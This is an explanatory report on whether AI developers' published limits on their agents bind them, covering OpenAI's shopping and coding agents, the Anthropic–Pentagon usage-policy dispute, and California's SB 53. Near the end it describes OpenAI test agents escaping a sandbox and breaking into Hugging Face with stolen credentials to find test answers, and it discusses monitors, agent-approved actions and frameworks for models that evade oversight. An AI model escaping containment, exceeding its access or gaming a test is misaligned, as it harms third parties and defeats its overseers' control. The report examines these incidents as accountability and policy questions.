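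Shops and airlines can restrict Dots more firmly than OpenAI's own posts do. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Muse from shopping on its site almost immediately, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents the week Wallet launched. OpenAI can't edit those companies' rules, so it can only try to persuade them. It published a guide for businesses alongside Wallet, and one of the guide's aims is agent access.

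### Coding agents that approve each other's work

Coding agents run into approval limits far more often than shopping agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of commands. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run most commands freely. In manual approval mode, it asks a person before it does something outside the sandbox. OpenAI has since added a mode called Auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests.

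OpenAI says the second agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy, the environment the command would run in and the harm it might do. Its main argument for the change is productivity, because a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to get permission to fetch a web page. Apache Magpie also wants fewer prompts, but because people stop reading them.

According to OpenAI, sessions in the new mode stop for a human about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode, and the reviewing agent approves around 99 percent of the requests it sees. When it refuses one, Codex often finds a safer way to continue. The company says the mode catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped, and did well enough on tests of dangerous actions for OpenAI to use it internally.

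The 99 percent approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless or that the reviewer is lenient. In an invented example, a careful person would refuse 120 of 10,000 requests. A reviewer that refused 100, 90 of them correctly, would have a 99 percent approval rate and let 30 bad actions through. A tired programmer who clicked "approve" on nearly everything might let 100 through. The automatic reviewer would be safer than that programmer, but less safe than one who read every request. OpenAI's approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests get past the reviewer or how many get past real users in manual mode, and the comparison depends on both.

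Auto-review also means that an agent's approval could satisfy the wording of a developer's promise that every risky action needs approval. GitHub avoided this problem in its February sentence by specifying humans.

### What replaced each limit

| Limit | When stated | Presented as temporary? | Later position | Safeguard in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User enters passwords | January 2025 | Part of a preview | Dots can sign in themselves (December 2026) | Password manager |
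| User enters payment details | January 2025 | Part of a preview | Dots pay through Wallet (November 2026) | Payment token and a security check |
| User approves each purchase | January 2025 | Part of a preview; in 2026 OpenAI said it expected to relax this | Still in force in Wallet | Spending limits and advance approval planned |
| Agent refuses account transfers | January 2025 | Part of a preview; no expiry note in July 2025 | Kept in July 2025, with a lower refusal rate | Training, as before |
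| Agent pauses on sensitive sites if the user leaves | July 2025 | Yes | Dots work in the background (September 2026) | Read-only background research, approvals and an activity view |
| Memory switched off | July 2025 | Yes | Dots learn about the user (2026) | A separate check before a Dot acts |
| Person approves Codex's actions outside the sandbox | Manual approval mode | No promise to keep it as the only mode | Auto-review offered as an alternative | A second agent |
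| Person can deny tool calls under MCP | November 2024 | No, but only a "should" | Same advice in November 2025 | None needed |

OpenAI broke no clear promise in any of these rows. It had presented most of the limits as temporary, and the purchase rule, which it expects to relax, still holds. It is unclear whether Dots refuse account transfers as Operator did. Wallet doesn't contradict that refusal, since buying with a card is different from moving money between bank accounts.

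The record is weaker on publishing evidence before release. OpenAI published its test results for ChatGPT agent and its account of the safeguards in Dots on the day it released each product. It published its explanation of Auto-review a week after the release. OpenAI had evidently done some of the testing earlier, but outsiders had no chance to examine the results and object before customers were using the new versions.

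OpenAI's stated reasons for widening access also changed, from safety and usability to efficiency. In January 2025 it planned to offer Operator to more subscribers once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". Dots went first to subscribers on expensive plans, and when Ortiz asked why, Sam Altman said that the agents needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them. When OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, it attributed the timing to improvements in efficiency. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried Dots with some of these subscribers in November, so it may well have learned something about safety too.

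OpenAI could handle delegated purchases differently, because it has announced that change but not yet made it. It could now publish the rate of mistaken or disputed Wallet purchases and say how low that rate must fall before a Dot may buy things without asking. Customers could then check whether OpenAI had met its own condition before it removed the limit.

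## Do usage policies stop customers from giving agents forbidden autonomy?

OpenAI can limit what Dots do because it builds and runs them. Many companies and governments instead build their own agents on a provider's model, and the provider relies on its usage policy to limit those agents. Early in 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use, which banned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, lost its Pentagon contract and ended up in two lawsuits.

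### How a provider enforces its policy

A usage policy is part of the contract, so a customer that breaks the policy breaches the contract, and the provider can suspend the customer's access.

A usage policy does not change the model itself. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. It also runs safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The third layer is the usage policy, under which customers agree not to use Claude for purposes it isn't ready for.

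Providers can detect forbidden content more easily than forbidden autonomy. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the provider can see that in the text of the request. But suppose a shop has agreed that a person will approve every payment its agent makes. The provider can see the model's payment request and the reply "approved", but not whether a person or a script sent that reply. To find out, it would need the shop's records or a complaint from somebody who knew.

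Suspension is more effective once a provider has found a breach. An agent that runs on the provider's servers needs a new response from the model for every step, so it stops as soon as the provider cuts it off. But the customer can rebuild the agent on a rival's model.

How much of this works depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What it can do about a breach |
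|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own servers | Requests and answers | Block requests or suspend the customer |
| On the Pentagon's classified systems | Nothing directly | Complain, go to court or withhold the next version |
| On the customer's computers, from downloaded weights | Nothing | Go to court, if it ever finds out |

Usage policies are hardest to enforce on downloaded weights, because the developer can't take back a copy and a skilled user can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

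Anthropic has almost as little control over Claude on classified systems. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. *The New York Times*, in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), names Palantir, which analyses data for the military, as one of these companies. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores how risky each prompt is, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" in this setting. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company can influence a model only before the Pentagon deploys it.

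Anthropic could still ask questions, but doing so turned out to be risky. After American forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the use. The Pentagon still cited an executive's questions to a contractor as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software.

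### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for more than a year. Anthropic had already loosened the rest of its policy for military customers, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating to put Claude on another military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that similar wording be added to all the department's AI contracts. The deadline was 180 days, according to Lawfare, a national security law site.

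Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Hegseth said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

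Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That same day the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

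### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that suspended the designation under one law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war.

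The courts then reached opposite results:

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" sabotages or subverts a system | Anyone sabotages or "otherwise manipulate[s]" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
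| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Practical result | No government-wide ban and no boycott by contractors | The Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in military work |

Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, but by August it had largely dropped that claim and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

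The majority in Washington read the 2018 law as covering even well-meant manipulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

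Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### Could the restrictions have endangered operations?

The government mainly argued that a supplier's limits could make a weapon or an intelligence system fail mid-mission. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted a veto. He said that in December 2025 its leaders had offered exceptions to the exclusions if the Pentagon called to ask permission at the time. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations.

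Unlike a contract clause, training can make a model refuse a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that it had acted maliciously. The incident still shows that a limit designed for the public can interfere with government work.

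Anthropic replied that it couldn't alter a model after delivery and that the government tested each version before using it. The majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*).

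This concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to every other supplier's models. It also supports Anthropic's case for excluding autonomous weapons, because if the Pentagon can't predict how a model will behave, it has good reason to keep a person in charge of the weapon. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians.

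The reliability argument makes the weapons exclusion partly temporary, though, because Anthropic would have less reason to keep it once its models were good enough. The case for the surveillance exclusion would be less likely to weaken as models improved. Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI can learn from huge amounts of data about Americans, and a more capable model would make that problem worse.

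### What refusing cost

Hegseth cancelled a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Losing other customers was the larger danger for Anthropic. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the label.

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it might lose between half and all of its revenue from military contractors and similar customers, and its total 2026 revenue could fall by billions of dollars. Reuters reports that the company says the Washington designation has already cost it billions, but Anthropic has a reason to overestimate its losses because it is suing over them. Most of the losses in Lin's order are ones Anthropic feared, because her injunction blocked the broadest measures after a month.

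### What other suppliers accepted

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, a much wider exclusion than Anthropic's. OpenAI then removed those words in a rewrite that it said made the policy clearer, but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons.

By July 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, which the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Many pages are heavily redacted, so they only partly show the limits each company negotiated.

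OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's stand, according to Fortune (2026). Altman wrote that the agreement included two principles, "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force", as quoted by TechYes. He added that the Pentagon already reflected both in law and policy.

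These limits sound like Anthropic's but may be considerably weaker. A commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, so "human responsibility" doesn't require a person to approve each strike. On the five-level scale of autonomy, the commander could be only an observer. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal permits any use the government considers legal.

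Critics also doubt the surveillance limit. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that a caveat about "intentional" surveillance was a "get out of jail free card". Another critic in the article, former Army official Brad Carson, co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

The Intercept also obtained a version of OpenAI's contract that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon has since said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI, but it hadn't released the final text when The Intercept published its article in September. The wording matters because a provider can't monitor or suspend users on a classified network, so if the model also rarely refuses requests,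 there are almost no technical safeguards against forbidden uses.

Even a clear exclusion may be hard to enforce. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon can buy AI through flexible agreements in which the parties negotiate both the limits and how to settle disputes. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders can't tell what a supplier could do about a breach.

In May 2026 seven companies agreed to allow "any lawful use" on classified networks. Claw Times, citing The Guardian, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Google had dropped its pledge against weapons in 2025.

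### Did the promise bind Anthropic?

Anthropic could have kept its contract by deleting two exclusions, but it refused, even though Hegseth had told it what would happen. That refusal is much stronger evidence of constraint than a promise nobody wanted to break.

It is harder to show that Anthropic refused because of its published policy. Amodei believed that Claude was unsafe for both uses, and the company told the court that giving way would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Anthropic might have refused for those reasons even without a published policy. It also gave up most of its other restrictions on military use during the negotiations. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it withdrew its promise to pause development, so publishing a promise was not enough to make Anthropic keep it.

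Publicity may be why Anthropic kept its promise. By late February newspapers were covering the dispute, so Anthropic would have had to back down in front of its staff and customers. These "audience costs" (Fearon's term) made the promise harder to amend, even though Anthropic had no formal rule against changing it.

Publicity may also have increased what Anthropic lost by keeping its promise. If Lin is right about the government's motives, the government punished Anthropic for arguing in public, and a quiet refusal would have lost it only the contract. If the Washington majority is right, the refusal alone was enough to prompt the government's action. Either way, other suppliers now know that they can lose more than one customer by limiting military use. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands,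 according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### Did it keep autonomy out of weapons?

There is little sign that Anthropic's refusal limited what the Pentagon can do. This is an extreme case of the earlier example of customers switching to a careless rival, because the Pentagon is a single customer with at least seven other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

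The exclusions may have mattered more while Claude had no competition. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, it was still the only model of its kind on classified networks in early March, because OpenAI's and xAI's weren't ready. American forces were then using Claude in the war with Iran. If the Pentagon had wanted such a model to run a weapon by itself, it would have had to break its contract or wait a few months for a rival's model.

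The Pentagon may not have wanted to use Claude for either excluded purpose. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to. If that's true, the exclusions prevented nothing in the short run, and the two sides were fighting over who would decide later. Anthropic couldn't have checked the Pentagon's statement, since it couldn't see what Claude was doing on those networks.

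## When does the law make a published commitment binding?

Anthropic's limits on military use were legally binding because the Pentagon had accepted them in a contract. Most public non-goals are not part of a contract. Neither were AI companies' safety frameworks, but in September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law took effect in January 2026, and by 10 February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking it.

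### California's SB 53

The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is usually called by its bill number, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

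A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

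The framework needs to address only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An agent that merges a faulty bug fix does not normally pose such a risk.

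SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks, either. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its framework could still be liable for breaking it.

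The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that this does little to deter large AI companies, noting that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

A company can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for a good justification.

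Suppose a large developer's framework forbids its agents to merge changes to the company's own security software. If an agent merges such a change on 1 March, the company has broken the law. If the company deletes the rule on 28 February, the same merge appears to be lawful, as long as the company publishes the new text and its reasons by 30 March. In the earlier model, SB 53 raises C, the cost of getting caught in a breach, but adds very little to A, the cost of amending openly. It does at least require the company to explain the change. Anthropic and Google explained voluntarily when they withdrew promises, but OpenClaw gave no explanation when it rewrote its list.

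### New York, the European Union and promises outside the framework

New York's RAISE Act also requires the leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with such a law. In the European Union, the AI Act has required the leading developers to adopt a safety framework since August 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models places similar duties on companies that sign it. Gallagher points out that all these rules build on the companies' existing voluntary frameworks and largely leave it to the companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to check compliance.

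The duty to follow a framework generally doesn't cover a non-goal that a developer publishes elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't apply to OpenClaw, Apache Magpie or the chrisleekr bot unless their developers train enormous models of their own. It does apply to OpenAI, but the company's promise that Operator would ask before buying groceries was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies wherever a company makes them, so a false claim in a blog post about how the company contains dangerous models could break the law. A developer must also publish a report with each new model that includes any general restrictions on its use. This makes usage policies easier to find, but the law doesn't require the developer to enforce them against customers. SB 53 also wouldn't have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, because it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition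 of catastrophic risk and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wasn't sure the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests.

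A table in the framework lists each capability level, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI should apply. For High cybersecurity capability, one entry calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment", which means extensive use of the model inside the company.

Misalignment here means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who monitor it. The neighbouring column, on risk, describes models that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

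The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require the safeguards, because the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI answered that the two columns should be read together, so it needs the safeguards only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, because the risk arises only then. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promises to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

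Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version written before the dispute by someone with no stake in it, is slightly more tentative. It says a High cybersecurity rating "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

Other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's reading. A second table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the cybersecurity line would add little to that rule. However, the second table lists only "potential" responses, so OpenAI could say that the cybersecurity line makes one of them a requirement.

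The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability as one argument OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued in a safeguards report that the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. Instead, OpenAI treated the lack of autonomy as a reason it didn't need the safeguards at all.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had met the requirement anyway, because it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

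There has been no public ruling on the dispute. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation under SB 53, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

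### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills when agents running on them escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

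Johnston argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on its February defence because the agents had worked for days without human direction. Several experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) went further, saying that the models seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level. Under the framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

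The wording again left room for argument. One definition of Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had met the threshold, but acknowledged that OpenAI could demand evidence of more severe exploits than those in the attack. OpenAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether the models had reached it.

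### California's lawsuit

California sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November 2026. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of repeatedly giving the public and its customers misleading assurances. The introduction to the complaint summarises them:

- OpenAI had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
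- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing real damage.
- It ran its experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight.

California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

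No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, while California accuses it of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

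The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, considers the gap a mistake. The gap is easiest to see in the rules on reporting incidents to the state, where most categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. There are no reports that the attack caused any of these. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. California could still have argued that OpenAI had broken its own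 framework, but it would have faced the same disputes over wording.

The Unfair Competition Law also offers the state more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines. In this case California is seeking court orders to change how OpenAI operates, repayment of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53, but a misleading statement that reached millions of people might amount to far more violations, depending on how the court counts them.

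A win for California wouldn't necessarily show that OpenAI's public assurances were binding. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public and could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. The claim that OpenAI misled people is a better test of whether those assurances were binding.

### Deception law and promissory estoppel

Consumer-deception laws are much older than SB 53, and most apply to businesses of any kind. They generally prohibit companies from misleading customers about something that matters to their decisions, even in statements outside a contract. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive partly under such a law. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT while "falsely assuring users it was safe." The state is seeking up to $10,000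 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is pending. In response to several states' lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI has said it built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

Deception law can apply to a non-goal that SB 53 does not cover. If a developer advertised that its agent never merged code while knowing that it did, a regulator could act whether or not the developer trained its own models. A sincere promise that the developer later withdrew would be harder to challenge, because the statement was true when customers read it. The developer takes a larger risk if it changes the product and leaves the old promise on its website. OpenAI labels old launch posts as outdated, which helps readers and probably also reduces its legal risk.

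Promissory estoppel protects people who relied on a promise that wasn't part of a contract. A court can enforce the promise if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, someone did, and it would be unjust to leave them with the loss.

*Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) applied this idea to an internet company. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs. Barnes said a Yahoo official had promised by phone to have the profiles taken down, and that she had relied on this promise, but they were still up nearly two months later. A federal appeals court allowed her to pursue a claim based on the promise, although federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court didn't decide whether Barnes should win, and it said that a general policy on monitoring content, unlike a clear promise to a particular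 person, would not be enough to support such a claim.

Most public non-goals look more like the general policy. A customer would have a better claim if a salesperson had told them in writing that the agent would never merge code, and the customer had then spent $40,000 connecting the agent to their systems. Even then, a court might award only the $40,000 and leave the developer free to drop the limit for everyone.

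A developer can bind itself more tightly by making the promise to a regulator. When OpenAI restructured its business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This duty is broad and doesn't limit any specific product, but OpenAI can't remove it by editing a web page.

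| Route | Promises it can reach | Who can sue | What happens if the developer openly changes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to follow a framework | Those in a large frontier developer's framework | California's attorney general | The new text applies, and the developer must publish its reasons |
| SB 53's ban on misleading statements | Statements about catastrophic risk, in any document | California's attorney general | Earlier misleading statements remain violations |
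| Consumer-deception law | Statements that mislead customers | State authorities, and customers in some states | Earlier misleading statements remain violations |
| Promissory estoppel | Clear promises that someone relied on | The person who relied on the promise | That person may still recover losses |

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

A company that risks a fine for breaking its framework has a reason to put less in it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which left its more detailed scaling policy outside the legal requirements. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, because it defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards at each one. Gallagher's article presents the findings of the Midas Project, which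 is a party to these disputes, but the existence of the two documents is not in doubt.

OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it met the requirements of California and the EU, and said that its Preparedness Framework included practices that went beyond the law. The new framework covers publicly released models. It covers models used internally only "in some cases", where the risk is that they will get around oversight. The February dispute was about internal use. Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in a February article, but called the Preparedness Framework voluntary in a July one.

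Both companies could have given their detailed policies legal force, but they wrote another document instead. This is fairly good evidence that liability leads companies to promise less, at least in the text that the law enforces. But two companies are a small sample, and OpenAI may have wanted one document for several regulators, since it also had to satisfy EU rules.

A court may not accept the separation. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seem to fit that description. An attorney general could argue that a company must follow such a policy even if it publishes a weaker document alongside it. Even if that argument failed, a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could still break the ban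 on misleading statements.

Liability doesn't easily explain Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in a separate document, and its stated reasons included competition and governments' slow progress. Companies were also weakening voluntary promises before SB 53, as Google did with its ban on AI for weapons.

The evidence that liability makes companies write more vaguely is weaker. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, five months before California enacted SB 53. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called that standard "super vague" at the time. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI promised to make its wording more precise, although the intended change would require safeguards in fewer cases.

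Clear wording hadn't worked well without liability either. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have had a much simpler case with that rule than with OpenAI's table. That also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove such rules.

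Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards. In American accounting, an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it, so a company can't make an audit easier by rewriting the rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to write good standards. Companies may sometimes prefer stricter law because it would bind their competitors. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request in August 2026.
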